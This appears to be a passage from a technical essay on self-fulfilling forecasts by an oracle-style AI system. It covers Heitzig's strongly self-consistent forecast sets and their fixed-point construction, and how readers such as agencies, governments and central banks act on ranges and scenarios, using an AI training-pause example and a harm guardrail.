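If the labs will see the report, they will react to both numbers, and the published half has to remain correct after they do. The original curve covers only announcements of a single number, so suppose the labs respond to a pair as they would to its average. With 0.35 as the withheld half, the published half p has to satisfy p = g((0.35 + p)/2). The only solution is 0.25, because the average is then 0.30 and g(0.30) = 0.25. A correct report would read "35% if this forecast had stayed private, 25% now that it is public".

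Adding the withheld number has reduced three self-consistent answers to one, because that number stays fixed and keeps the labs from reacting fully to the other. This depends on how much weight the labs give the withheld number. If they give it only a quarter, there are three solutions again, at 0.23, 0.65 and 0.71. The Scaffold therefore has to query the Predictor about the effect of outputting the whole pair, rather than work out the two numbers separately and join them afterwards.

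Keeping a random sample of answers secret can check such reports, because it is a randomized trial of publication. Suppose a system handles 1,000 similar questions, keeps a random 50 of its answers secret and publishes the rest. If the event happens in 35% of the secret cases and 20% of the published ones, the difference of 15 points has a standard error of about 7. That is fairly good evidence that publishing lowers the risk on average, though it can't show what publishing would do to this particular pause.

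## Reporting a set that stays true once announced

Like a paired report, a list of forecasts must still be correct after people read all of it. Suppose the system gives the adviser both stable forecasts for the training pause, "0.2 or 0.8". Either number would come true if the system announced it alone. But the labs see both, and if they act on the midpoint, the risk of a breach becomes g(0.5) = 0.5, which isn't on the list.

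The founder in Heitzig's example has the same problem. Her self-consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, but in his model of her reactions, the start-up has a 41% chance of success if she hears all three. Each of the three is the correct probability only when the oracle announces it alone.

The midpoint is a fair first guess at how people react to several probabilities. Smithson (2015), in *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict*, reanalyzed a survey from 24 countries in which people read sentences from a climate report, with phrases such as "very likely", and gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability that the writers meant. The midpoint of the lowest and highest was within 0.05 of the best estimate 75% of the time, compared with 60% and 49% for two other formulas. People who get numerical forecasts from several advisers also typically average them, according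 to *Combining Probability Forecasts*. But in eight studies with 7,334 participants, people were more inclined to treat verbal forecasts as adding up, so that "likely" from two advisers became "very likely", which is a reason to use numbers in a list of forecasts.

None of this covers a list with a gap in the middle, such as "either 0.2 or 0.5", which is the form the adviser would receive. Smithson knew of no study of such statements.

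### A condition that is too easy to meet

An obvious repair is to report a weakly self-consistent set of probabilities, meaning one that contains whatever probability results from announcing the whole set. The list "0.2, 0.5 or 0.8" qualifies because its midpoint is 0.5, and the risk after announcing it is then 0.5.

Too many sets pass. The range from 0 to 1 passes for every question but gives the adviser no information. The single forecasts 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 also pass, so the system would still have to choose among them. A set can even pass when it includes risks that no announcement could produce. The range from 0.05 to 0.30 passes because its midpoint, 0.175, leads to a risk of 0.1875, which is within the range, yet no number the system could announce would bring the risk below 0.10.

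Weak self-consistency also depends on readers accepting the whole set. A lab that dismisses 0.8 as alarmist and prepares for "0.2 or 0.5" is in effect acting on 0.35, the average of the two. If the other labs do the same, the risk is 0.275, and the list "0.2, 0.5 or 0.8" is wrong again.

### Counting every part of the set

Heitzig's stronger condition takes account of every part of the set. To test a candidate set, the forecaster would:

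1. List its parts. These are the numbers on their own, every combination of them, the whole set, and the empty part, which stands for giving no answer.
2. Estimate, for each part, the probability that the event would have if the system announced only that part.
3. Collect all these probabilities into a new set.

If the new set is the same as the old one, the set is strongly self-consistent. No part of the set leads to a probability outside it, and every probability in the set results from some part of it.

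In symbols, let f(C) be the probability of the event after the system announces the set C. The operator F collects the reactions to all the parts:

F(C) = the set of all f(C′), where C′ is any part of C.

A strongly self-consistent set is one with F(C) = C. (For infinite sets, Heitzig also includes any number that the collected probabilities approach without reaching, and he counts only parts that contain their own limits in this way.)

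The regulator who ignores accident forecasts below 0.5, and for whom no single number is right, gives a small example. Suppose that it acts on the midpoint of whatever it hears, and stays out if it hears nothing. The set to test is "0.3 or 0.7":

| Part announced | Midpoint | What the regulator does | Risk of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | none | stays out | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | stays out | 0.7 |
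| 0.7 | 0.7 | steps in | 0.3 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.5 | steps in | 0.3 |

The last column contains exactly 0.3 and 0.7, so the set is strongly self-consistent. If the system announces it, the regulator steps in and the risk is 0.3. Heitzig suggests that when no single forecast is correct, the width of the smallest such set, here 40 percentage points, measures how much indeterminacy the forecaster can't remove. Unlike separate forecasts for each action, the set doesn't show that stepping in lowers the risk.

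### Why there is always a smallest set

A question may have many strongly self-consistent sets, and Heitzig proposes reporting the smallest. His rule could serve as one of the explicit criteria that Bengio and colleagues require for the Scaffold's choices.

A smallest set exists by the Knaster-Tarski theorem, which concerns operations whose result never shrinks when the set they are applied to grows. F is such an operation because adding numbers to a set keeps all its old parts, and therefore keeps all the old reactions and may add new ones. The reaction to a set as a whole doesn't behave this way, which is the technical reason for looking at parts.

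To prove this, call a set C self-contained if F(C) lies inside C. The range from 0 to 1 is self-contained. Let M be the set of numbers that belong to every self-contained set. M lies inside each self-contained set C, so F(M) lies inside F(C), which lies inside C. Since this holds for every such C, F(M) lies inside M. Applying F to both sides shows that F(F(M)) lies inside F(M), so F(M) is also self-contained. M therefore lies inside F(M), so the two are equal and M is strongly self-consistent. Every other strongly self-consistent set is self-contained and so includes M.

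This argument doesn't require a continuous reaction, so it still applies when the regulator switches suddenly. It also doesn't require anyone to judge which outcome is better. The rule gives equivalent answers however someone phrases the question. "Announce the lowest self-consistent forecast" would not, because it gives a 0.2 risk of a breach if the adviser asks about a breach, but a 0.2 chance that the pause will hold if she asks about that instead.

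M can't be empty, because the empty part always contributes one number, the no-answer baseline. The baseline belongs to every strongly self-consistent set and determines which of them is smallest. If the forecaster left out the empty part, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 would each form a strongly self-consistent set alone. None of these sets contains another, and the only set contained in all of them would be a blank report.

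It therefore matters what "no answer" means. Heitzig allows it to mean either a refusal or a world in which nobody asked an oracle, and he points out that the proofs work for both. The report can still differ, because the two readings give the training pause different baselines, 0.45 and 0.35.

### Building the set from the baseline

The proof shows that the smallest set exists without finding it. To find it, the forecaster can start with no answer and apply F again and again. For the training pause, with a baseline of 0.45 and labs that act on midpoints, the first rounds give:

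| Round | Numbers in the set |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.40, 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.25, 0.2625, 0.275, 0.2875, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 |

Round 2 adds 0.40 because announcing 0.45 leads to a risk of 0.40. In round 3, announcing 0.40 leads to 0.30, and announcing 0.40 and 0.45 together (midpoint 0.425) leads to 0.35. Later rounds add more numbers below 0.2875, down towards 0.2.

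Heitzig proves that these rounds approach the smallest set if the reaction to sets is continuous. Without continuity, the forecaster might have to continue even after infinitely many rounds. Caprio, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces*, prove a closely related result for any continuous updating rule whose output never shrinks when the set grows. They also study rules that change over time, and construct outer limits containing every path the updates could take. A system that publishes every week might need something similar, since the labs' reactions are unlikely to stay the same all year.

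### The founder's two answers

Heitzig works this out for the start-up. The founder's reaction to a single number is a smooth curve g that rises from 0.05 when the oracle announces 0 to 0.95 when it announces 1. The curve's slope is about 0.49 at the self-consistent forecast 0.1, 1.17 at 0.8 and 0.79 at 0.9, so 0.1 and 0.9 are stable and 0.8 is the tipping point. If the oracle gives no answer, the start-up has a 40% chance.

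If the founder hears a set, she responds only to its lowest and highest numbers, and a wide spread unsettles her and pulls the chance of success back towards 0.4. If m is the midpoint of the set and w is its width,

f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) × g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4.

For the list 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, m is 0.5 and w is 0.8. The curve gives g(0.5) = 0.417, so the chance is 0.52 × 0.417 + 0.48 × 0.4 = 0.41.

To build the smallest set, the forecaster starts at 0.40. Announcing 0.40 leads to 0.31, announcing both leads to 0.27, and the numbers keep falling towards 0.1. The set Heitzig computed contains everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus isolated points including 0.27, 0.31 and 0.40. When he repeated the calculation on finer grids, he found more gaps.

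An answer like that is awkward to report and, more seriously, omits 0.8 and 0.9, although each would come true if the oracle announced it. The baseline of 0.4 is below the tipping point, so the process moves towards 0.1 and never reaches those higher forecasts.

Heitzig therefore offers a second, even-handed answer, which is the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every self-consistent single forecast. To find this set, the forecaster starts from all of these numbers and applies F as before. For the start-up, the set contains every number from 0.10 to 0.90.

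Both answers are correct once announced, but they lead to different outcomes. The ends of the minimal answer are 0.10 and 0.40, and by the formula, announcing it gives the start-up a 22% chance. Announcing the even-handed answer gives it a 41% chance. Heitzig regards the choice between them as a trade-off between a short answer and full coverage, and he doesn't settle it.

### When the answer is a plain range

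The gaps disappear if the oracle may report only ranges. For the founder, the smallest strongly self-consistent range is 0.10 to 0.40, which has the same endpoints as the fractured set and so has the same effect on her.

Heitzig also proves a theorem that makes the smallest range easy to find, under four conditions:

- People respond only to the two ends of the range.
- Their response changes continuously as the ends move.
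- The response to a range lies between the responses to its two ends, announced separately. He calls this "no overshoot".
- A higher single forecast never lowers the probability of the event.

The smallest range then runs from the no-answer baseline to the self-consistent forecast reached by repeatedly revising that baseline. Within any range, the bottom end leads to the lowest probability and the top end to the highest, so each end moves independently, along the same curve as a single forecast.

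The labs in the training-pause example satisfy all four conditions if they act on midpoints. With a baseline of 0.45, the bottom end moves down the curve and the top end stays put. With a baseline of 0.55, the reverse happens:

| Round | Baseline 0.45 | Baseline 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 only | 0.55 only |
| 2 | 0.40 to 0.45 | 0.55 to 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.55 to 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.25 to 0.45 | 0.55 to 0.75 |
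| 5 | 0.225 to 0.45 | 0.55 to 0.775 |
| Limit | 0.20 to 0.45 | 0.55 to 0.80 |

The adviser can read the first result as "45% if we had said nothing, falling towards 20% as the labs take the forecast into account". Only two other ranges are strongly self-consistent at that baseline, 0.20 to 0.50 and 0.20 to 0.80. The even-handed rule gives 0.20 to 0.80 both at that baseline and at a baseline of 0.55.

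Running the range from the baseline to the nearest stable forecast can produce a range that isn't strongly self-consistent. Suppose the founder's baseline were 0.6. The nearest stable forecast would be 0.9, but revision from 0.6 leads down to 0.1, because the tipping point is at 0.8. Announcing 0.6 leads to 0.54, which is outside the range of 0.6 to 0.9. In the training-pause example, using the nearest stable forecast gives the same answer as following the revisions, because the tipping point is exactly halfway between 0.2 and 0.8. Heitzig also objects that looking for the nearest forecast brings in an outside goal, which his rule was meant to avoid.

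### The jump at the tipping point

He defends leaving out the other stable forecasts on the ground that people who really start at the baseline don't reach them. That is sound if the forecaster knows the baseline well. Near the tipping point, a small error in the baseline changes the whole report:

| Baseline | Minimal range | Risk after announcing it | Even-handed range | Risk after announcing it |
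|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.20 to 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.49 | 0.20 to 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.51 | 0.51 to 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 to 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.50 |

When the baseline rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the minimal range goes from mostly reassuring to entirely alarming, and the resulting risk increases by about 45 percentage points. (At exactly 0.50, the range shrinks to the single number 0.50.) Few forecasters could estimate the baseline to within two percentage points for a one-off question about rival labs.

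The even-handed range doesn't move as long as the baseline stays between 0.20 and 0.80. It would suit the adviser better here, because it shows her that the pause might collapse even when the baseline looks fairly safe. But its midpoint is the tipping point, so the outcome depends heavily on how the labs weigh its two ends. If they put 60% of the weight on 0.80, they act on 0.56 and the risk is 0.62. If they put 60% on 0.20, they act on 0.44 and the risk is 0.38. The range is right in both cases, but it gives little idea which to expect. Unless the report also labels 0.5 as the tipping point, readers can't tell that expectations would tend to settle near one end.

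### Finite approximation

A computer can't go through every part of a set such as the range from 0 to 1. Heitzig therefore allows only ranges whose ends lie on a grid, and rounds the ends outward to the grid after each step. This leaves finitely many possible ranges, so the process has to stop.

With a grid of one percentage point and a baseline of 0.45, the bottom end for the training pause goes through 0.40, 0.30, 0.25, 0.22 and 0.21 and stops at 0.20. The number of queries depends mainly on the third condition. If the response to a range always lies between the responses to its ends, the Scaffold has to query the reactions to at most 101 single numbers, plus the baseline. Otherwise it may have to query all 5,151 ranges on the grid. If the sets didn't have to be ranges, there would be more than 10³⁰ of them.

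Because the process rounds outward, the grid answer always contains the exact one. Heitzig also proves that the grid answer very nearly reproduces itself. For a single probability on a grid with k steps, the exact reactions to the parts of the grid answer span a range whose ends are within 3/k of the reported ones, or three percentage points if each step is one percentage point.

The grid answer can still differ from the exact answer by more than three points. With a coarser grid of four points and a baseline of 0.51, just above the tipping point, rounding outward turns the baseline into a range from 0.48 to 0.52, which includes the tipping point. The bottom end then falls to 0.20 and the top end rises to 0.80. The exact answer is 0.51 to 0.80, so the approximation has added 31 points at the bottom. For a forecaster who doesn't know the baseline to within four points, the wider answer better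 reflects what they know. The Scaffold can also deliberately start from a range of plausible baselines instead of one number, and the report will then widen automatically whenever that range includes the tipping point.

Questions with more than two outcomes are harder. If the adviser asks which of three labs will resume training first, each forecast is a triple of probabilities, and the report is a set of triples. The same proof shows that a smallest set exists, but the theorem about ranges no longer applies, because triples have no single order from low to high. Heitzig tries a simpler substitute that reports only a minimum probability for each outcome. When he simulated random reactions with three outcomes, the typical report still covered about a fifth of all possible forecasts, and some reports excluded almost none.

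### What the forecaster has to know

The general construction assumes that the forecaster knows how people would react to every possible set, but it only observes their reaction to the set it announces. Heitzig lists this among his open problems. Under the four conditions for the range theorem, the forecaster needs to know only the ordinary reaction curve and the baseline. How much this helps in practice depends on how closely real readers meet those conditions.

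It is doubtful that they respond only to the two ends when given a list. *Partial Ambiguity* (Chew, Miao and Zhong, 2017) studied bets on a deck of 100 red and black cards in unknown proportions. In one version, the number of red cards lay somewhere in a range around 50. In another, it was one of two numbers, such as 20 or 80, and in a third it lay in one of two separate ranges at the extremes. People's attitudes to the three versions differed. Card bets are very different from decisions at AI labs, but the result is a reason not to assume that "0.2 or 0.8" and "0.2 to 0.8" would have the same effect. If the Scaffold finds a range, it should publish it as a range.

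Readers also interpret ranges differently. In three studies reported in *At Home on the Range?*, Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015) found that people differ substantially in how they imagine the likelihood to be spread over a numerical range. These differences change where in the range the risk ends up, but they don't change the ends that the theorem gives, provided that the response still falls between the responses to the two ends.

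A reaction to the range's width is more dangerous. Suppose the labs take any range wider than 30 points as a sign that the system has lost track of events, and their alarm raises the risk to 0.85. Announcing the even-handed range of 0.20 to 0.80 then makes it false. The construction can fix this by giving the range 0.20 to 0.85, which is strongly self-consistent under the new reaction, but only if someone has considered how the labs would respond to a wide range. The minimal range of 0.20 to 0.45 is only 25 points wide, so it doesn't cause this alarm.

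Such reports are also hard to check against outcomes, because one breach or one quiet year can't show whether "0.20 to 0.45" was right. Heitzig sketches an architecture in which a neural network predicts an ordinary probability for each report the system might give. The system publishes the range, keeps the network's prediction for that range secret, and scores the prediction once the outcome is known. For the training pause, the log would contain a published range of 0.20 to 0.45 and a secret prediction of 0.26. The network would also learn from these scores as they come in. The Scientist AI design forbids this within a training run, so the two designs aren't yet compatible.

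Heitzig also leaves open when the minimal and even-handed answers coincide, which should be the standard one, and whether the choice of rule could still allow steering. He also asks whether forcing the baseline into every answer does any harm, and in some cases it fairly clearly does. For the regulator whose warnings follow g(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p, a forecast of 0.4 is exactly right. If the regulator issues no warnings without a forecast, the baseline is 0.6, and the smallest strongly self-consistent range has to include it. A forecast of 0.6 leads to a risk of 0.3, so the range has to include that too. It needs to extend no further than 0.30 to 0.60, but the regulator still gets a range 30 points wide instead of one correct number. A Scaffold that finds exactly one self-consistent forecast should therefore announce it, and use Heitzig's construction only when it finds several or none.

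## Acting on several forecasts at once

Suppose the system reports that the risk of a breach of the training pause is between 0.20 and 0.80. How readers should respond depends on whether they can affect where in that range the risk ends up. A small country's safety agency, which the labs ignore, can't affect it, so it has to decide under uncertainty, as it would with a vague storm forecast. A large government can make public commitments that the labs take seriously, so it is partly choosing between a pause that will probably hold and one that will probably collapse. It needs to know what would bring about each outcome.

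Climate researchers argued about a similar distinction in 2001. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had published 40 scenarios for future emissions in 2000 without saying how likely any of them was. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected that users would make up their own probabilities. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on how societies develop and respond, so nobody can assign probabilities to future emissions as if they were outcomes of repeated experiments.

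Both sides were right, but about different readers. A coastal town can't do much about world emissions, so it needs probabilities to decide how high to build its sea wall. Governments negotiating a limit on emissions have less use for the probability that they will agree on one than for a forecast of what each limit would lead to. The scenarios only loosely resemble self-consistent forecasts, because they differed in their assumptions about population, economic growth and technology, not in what would happen if someone announced them.

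### The agency's inspection decision

Suppose the safety agency can inspect new AI models before its country's hospitals and power companies install them. Inspections cost 40 whether or not a lab breaks the pause, and they prevent a loss of 100 that the country would otherwise suffer if one does. Without inspections, the expected loss is 100 times the probability of a breach, so inspections are worthwhile when that probability is above 0.4, which is inside the reported range.

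The agency could use one of three common rules:

| Rule | Inspect | Don't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case (highest expected loss in the range) | 40 | 80 |
| Largest regret (most the agency could lose by not making the better choice) | 20 | 40 |
| Equal weights on 0.2 and 0.8 (average expected loss) | 40 | 50 |

The regrets come from comparing the two choices at each end of the range. If the risk is 0.2, skipping the inspections leads to an expected loss of 20, which is 20 less than inspecting would cost. If the risk is 0.8, skipping them leads to an expected loss of 80, which is 40 more than inspecting would cost.

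Inspecting is the better choice under all three rules, but that would change if inspections cost 55. Inspecting would still be better under the worst-case rule, because 55 is less than the worst-case loss of 80 without inspections. It would be worse under the other two rules, because the largest regret would be 35 with inspections and 25 without, and the average loss would be 55 with inspections and 50 without. For a yes-or-no decision like this one, minimizing the largest regret always gives the same answer as acting on the midpoint of the range, while the worst-case rule gives the same answer as acting on the top end.

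Nothing in the forecast justifies equal weights. The agency can instead work out which weights would change its decision. If w is the chance that the labs settle at 0.8 rather than 0.2, the overall risk is 0.2 + 0.6w, which is above 0.4 when w is more than one third. So the agency only has to judge whether the pause has more than a one-in-three chance of collapsing.

The agency may also be able to wait. Suppose a month of watching the labs would reveal which way they were heading, and a breach during that month was very unlikely. The agency could then inspect only if the labs were heading for 0.8. With equal weights, the expected loss would be the average of 20 and 40, or 30. Waiting would therefore reduce the expected loss by up to 10 compared with inspecting immediately. Waiting is particularly useful when the range comes from two stable forecasts that are far apart, because the labs' direction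 should become clearer as they move towards one of them.

### When the range doesn't matter

If inspections cost 15, they are worth paying for under every forecast from 0.20 to 0.80, and if they cost 85, they are not worth it under any of them. The decision depends on which forecast is used only when the cost is between 20 and 80.

Loo, Jung and colleagues (2025) give a real example in *Scenario Projections of COVID-19 Burden in the US, 2024-2025*. They worked with the US Scenario Modeling Hub, which combines projections from independent research teams. Before a federal advisory committee discussed vaccine recommendations in June 2024, nine teams projected hospitalizations and deaths for the year to April 2025. The teams considered three possible recommendations (no vaccine, vaccination for high-risk groups, and vaccination for everyone eligible) and two rates at which the virus might evolve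 to escape existing immunity.

| Recommendation | Fewer hospitalizations if the virus evolves slowly | Fewer hospitalizations if it evolves quickly |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk groups only | 11% | 8% |
| Everyone eligible | 15% | 11% |

With vaccination recommended for everyone, the teams projected 550,000 hospitalizations if the virus evolved slowly and 814,000 if it evolved quickly. The difference of 264,000 is more than twice the 104,000 hospitalizations that the vaccines would prevent under fast evolution. But the wider recommendation prevented more hospitalizations and deaths at both rates, so a committee that cared only about those outcomes didn't need to know how fast the virus would evolve. (Including the cost of vaccination could have made the decision closer.)

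The projections put the season's main peak in December or January, but the largest wave came in August. Loo and colleagues argue that the projections are useful for comparing vaccine policies, not for predicting the course of the epidemic. That is reasonable, although a model that gets the timing of a wave wrong could also be wrong about how much an autumn vaccine would help.

A range can also be too wide to help. If the system reports 0 to 1 for the training pause, the agency would choose inspections at any cost below 100 under the worst-case rule and at any cost below 50 under the regret rule, but it could have worked out both thresholds without a forecast.

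### Deploy, abstain or defer

The guardrail that Heitzig would give a range of harm probabilities faces a similar decision, because it has to deploy, abstain or defer. Suppose the limit is a 5% chance of serious harm:

- If the range is 1% to 3%, the guardrail deploys, because even the upper probability is acceptable.
- If the range is 8% to 20%, it abstains, because even the lower probability is too high.
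- If the range is 2% to 9%, it defers to a person, because the limit falls inside the range.

Heitzig bases the choice on the upper probability but doesn't say how to separate abstaining from deferring. A simple way is to use the lower probability. A guardrail that used only the upper probability would follow the worst-case rule and reject the range of 2% to 9% along with the range of 8% to 20%. It would then block some actions that a short investigation might show to be safe.

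Deferring to a person is useful only if they can do something the guardrail can't. If the range is wide because data are missing, the person can look for more data. If it is wide because the labs could settle at either 0.2 or 0.8, studying the same reaction curve for longer won't narrow it. In that case, the guardrail should refer the decision to someone who can influence the labs' expectations, or at least find out what those expectations are.

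### The government's choice

The government can influence the labs. Suppose it would also lose 100 from a breach, and the labs currently expect a risk of 0.55. This is above the tipping point of 0.5, so their expectations will drift up to 0.8, where the government's expected loss is 80.

A joint public commitment might lower the labs' expectations to 0.45. They would then drift down to 0.2, and the expected loss would be 20. The commitment is worth up to 60 to the government, although it directly changes expectations by only 10 percentage points. A weaker commitment that lowered expectations only to 0.52 would have no lasting effect, because they would then drift up to 0.8.

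A lasting measure could change the reaction curve itself. Suppose the government introduces a penalty that cuts the risk of a breach by 11 points whatever the labs expect, though never below zero. The original curve is never more than 10 points above the diagonal in its upper half, so the self-consistent forecasts at 0.5 and 0.8 would disappear, leaving only the one at zero. Real penalties are unlikely to work so neatly, but the example shows why a measure with a modest effect at any one forecast can make a large difference to the outcome.

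The government therefore needs to know the tipping point, what the labs expect now, and how much each available measure would change their expectations or shift their curve. The range "0.20 to 0.80" contains none of this information.

The government could also make the pause less stable by treating the range as something outside its control. Under the worst-case rule, it would spend 40 on inspections. But if the labs took the preparations as a sign that the government expected a breach, their expectations might rise from 0.48 to 0.52, which would be enough for those expectations to keep rising towards 0.8. The small agency can prepare without this risk because the labs aren't watching it. A government that wants both inspections and a lasting pause should ask for a forecast of how the labs would react to the inspections.

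For such a reader, Levmore (2026) recommends conditional forecasts in *Capital Markets and Oracles*. In his example, a teacher can predict that a student will pass if he studies three hours a day, instead of giving a self-defeating warning that he will fail. The conditional forecast also shows the student how to get the result he wants.

Levmore points out that such two-step predictions are hard to disprove, as with the untested traffic forecast for Route A. He also thinks a prediction of doom is more likely to make people act. For the training pause, "about 0.2 with a joint commitment, about 0.8 without one" is much more useful to the government than a bare range, but the system still has to check that both numbers are still accurate after the labs have read them.

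### Forecasts that depend on an interest rate

Central banks are nearly always in the government's position. They forecast inflation and set an interest rate that affects it, and their published forecasts influence what firms, households and investors expect.

The Bank of England has traditionally based its forecast on the path of interest rates that financial markets expect. In the speech *Central reservations*, Taylor (2026), a member of the committee that sets the Bank's interest rate, says this created "a convoluted fixed-point problem". If the forecast showed inflation missing its 2% target after two or three years, readers could infer that the committee planned a different path for interest rates. They then had to work out how that path would change inflation, and so on. Taylor also notes that the committee often ended up signaling its plans through a forecast that officially only assumed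 what the market expected.

Including the central bank's response in the forecast causes a different problem. *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* (2026), an article from the Bank for International Settlements, describes a case where strong demand would raise inflation by two percentage points over two years, but the central bank halves that increase by raising interest rates. People who see only the smaller increase may wonder why the bank is raising rates, while people who see only the larger one may conclude that it is unable or unwilling to control inflation. The article suggests publishing one version of the scenario with the response and another that keeps interest rates on the path in the central forecast. This is the same kind of paired report that suited the regulator deciding whether to issue warnings.

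The article also surveys how 25 central banks communicate. About a quarter published numerical scenarios before the Covid-19 pandemic, and about 45% did in 2025. Almost 75% still published fan charts, which show a central forecast surrounded by shaded bands for less likely outcomes. Fan charts can't show two peaks, which is one reason to add scenarios. In 2020, for example, economic forecasts depended heavily on whether a vaccine would arrive soon. A fan chart centered on the average of the two cases could have been a poor guide to both, just as a chart centered on 0.5 would be for the training pause.

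People may overlook the condition in a conditional statement. In the 2010s, more than 55% of these banks described in words where interest rates were likely to go, but by 2025 only 20% did. According to the article, the public often heard such guidance as a promise, even when the bank had explicitly tied it to economic developments. An adviser who reads "0.2 if the labs make a joint commitment" might similarly remember only the 0.2.

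### The Bank of England's year of scenarios

In 2024, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting. He advised the Bank to drop fan charts, put less emphasis on the central forecast and add scenarios on topical risks, according to investingLive's *BoE Gov. Bailey committed to acting on Bernake's recommendations* (2024).

The Bank of England went further two years later, when a conflict in the Middle East made energy prices very hard to predict. Its April *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) set out three scenarios and no central forecast. Scenario A assumed that energy prices would follow market expectations, with mild knock-on effects on wages and other prices. Scenario B assumed a longer-lasting rise in energy prices with moderate knock-on effects, and Scenario C assumed a much larger rise with strong ones.

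Taylor reports that the reaction was mostly positive, but he had several objections. He argues that if a central bank doesn't give its own central view, markets and commentators may supply one. Forecasters also need a central case to construct the scenarios, so one exists even if the report omits it. He then presented the missing forecast as "Scenario T", which lay between A and B. Bank staff had placed the energy prices in Scenario C at roughly the 95th percentile, so the three published scenarios were far from equally likely. A reader who took the middle one as the central forecast would have expected somewhat too much inflation.

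Taylor also showed the paths for all nine combinations of three energy price levels and three strengths of knock-on effects. The published scenarios changed both together, so readers couldn't tell how much each contributed. The training-pause report would have a similar problem if it compared "a commitment and reassuring news" with "no commitment and alarming news". Of the two, the government controls only the commitment, so it needs to see their effects separately.

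The Bank of England's November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) returned to a central projection, alongside two scenarios, one with much higher energy prices and one with weaker demand. It also illustrates how the Bank might set interest rates in each scenario. Rates would be materially higher than in the central case if energy prices rose sharply again, and lower in the later years if demand weakened.

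These reports are more like forecasts for separate actions and outside events than like a set of self-consistent forecasts. The scenarios differ mainly in energy prices, which don't depend on what the Bank of England publishes. The circular part is the interest rate, which the Bank can choose. No single decision-maker controls the training pause. Several labs each respond to what they think the others will do, and the adviser can at best influence them.

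### How long the assumptions last

The most thorough evaluation of published scenarios is Howerton, Contamin and colleagues' *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (2023). It examines 14 rounds of projections that the Hub released between February 2021 and November 2022. Each round had four scenarios, which usually combined two possibilities for one uncertain factor, such as low or high vaccine uptake, with two for another, such as how easily a new variant spreads. Between four and nine teams made projections for each scenario.

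Howerton and colleagues first checked whether the scenarios had covered what happened. If a round assumed vaccine uptake of 70% or 80%, for instance, they checked whether actual uptake fell between the two. The scenarios covered the actual value for 14 of the 19 factors that had enough data to check.

But new variants made the assumptions outdated in half of the rounds. On average, an unexpected variant became dominant 22 weeks into the projections. The Hub also took an average of five weeks to release projections after defining the scenarios, and it cancelled one round because Omicron had emerged in the meantime. A set of forecasts for the training pause could go out of date in the same way, for example if a new company that had never promised to pause entered the race, so the report should list the events that would invalidate the forecasts.

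To judge the models separately from the assumptions, Howerton and colleagues kept only the weeks and scenarios closest to reality, which were 31% of the total. In these, the combined projection's 95% intervals contained 79% of the reported weekly case numbers. The median for individual teams was only 40%. The intervals were too narrow even when the assumptions were roughly right, but combining the teams helped a great deal. (The Hub's method preserved the differences between teams and didn't average them away.)

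The Bank of England now similarly separates forecast errors caused by surprises in the assumptions, such as an unexpected jump in energy prices, from other errors. Its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) follows Bernanke's advice that staff should highlight the other errors. This is a fair way to judge a conditional forecast, but it lets the forecaster blame almost any failure on the assumptions, so someone has to write them down beforehand.

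Neither evaluation tests self-consistency. The Hub's teams worked from assumptions about vaccine uptake, and Loo and colleagues carried over the previous year's. If an alarming projection persuaded more people to get vaccinated, that would appear as an error in the assumptions. Health officials want such projections. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* cites a survey in which 45 of 50 US states and territories expected predictive modeling to be useful in the next emergency, but this doesn't show how well officials would choose between several scenarios.

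### Do readers turn a set into one number?

A common objection is that readers will reduce any set of forecasts to a single number, so the forecaster might as well choose that number for them. Taylor mentions a warning from Charles Goodhart, a former member of the Bank's committee, that people given an odd number of scenarios tend to treat the middle one as the central one.

Experiments support part of this objection. McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026), in *Anchors aweigh?*, showed inflation forecasts in various formats to 300 members of the British public and 75 experts. Some charts showed only a single path, and others were dot plots of separate forecasts from nine forecasters. Neither format gives enough information to work out the probability that inflation will fall within a certain range. Nearly all the experts recognized this, but more than 75% of the public gave a probability.

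The dot plot is the closest of these formats to a list such as "0.2, 0.5 or 0.8". Members of the public rated the uncertainty it showed at about 2.2 out of 5, almost the same as for a single path. They apparently didn't see disagreement among nine forecasters as a sign of uncertainty. Fan charts worked better. About half the public could correctly read a probability from one, compared with about 17% for a plain range, although some of the other answers about the range were defensible. McMahon and colleagues didn't test scenarios, and none of their charts had two separate peaks.

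The objection is partly right about how people read, but that doesn't mean the forecaster should pick the number, because different readers need different ones. Suppose a chip supplier can spend 40 on extra capacity that will earn 100 if a lab breaks the pause and nothing otherwise. Like the safety agency, it breaks even at a probability of 0.4. If both use the worst-case rule, the agency acts on 0.80 and inspects, while the supplier acts on 0.20 and doesn't expand. No single forecast would lead to both choices, because one above 0.4 would make the supplier expand and one below 0.4 would make the agency skip its inspections.

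A single number would also leave out what matters most to the government, which is whether the risk can be changed. Reporting the midpoint would give 0.5 both for a risk of 0.5 that nobody can change and for a risk that could settle at either 0.2 or 0.8, but a public commitment is worth far more in the second case.

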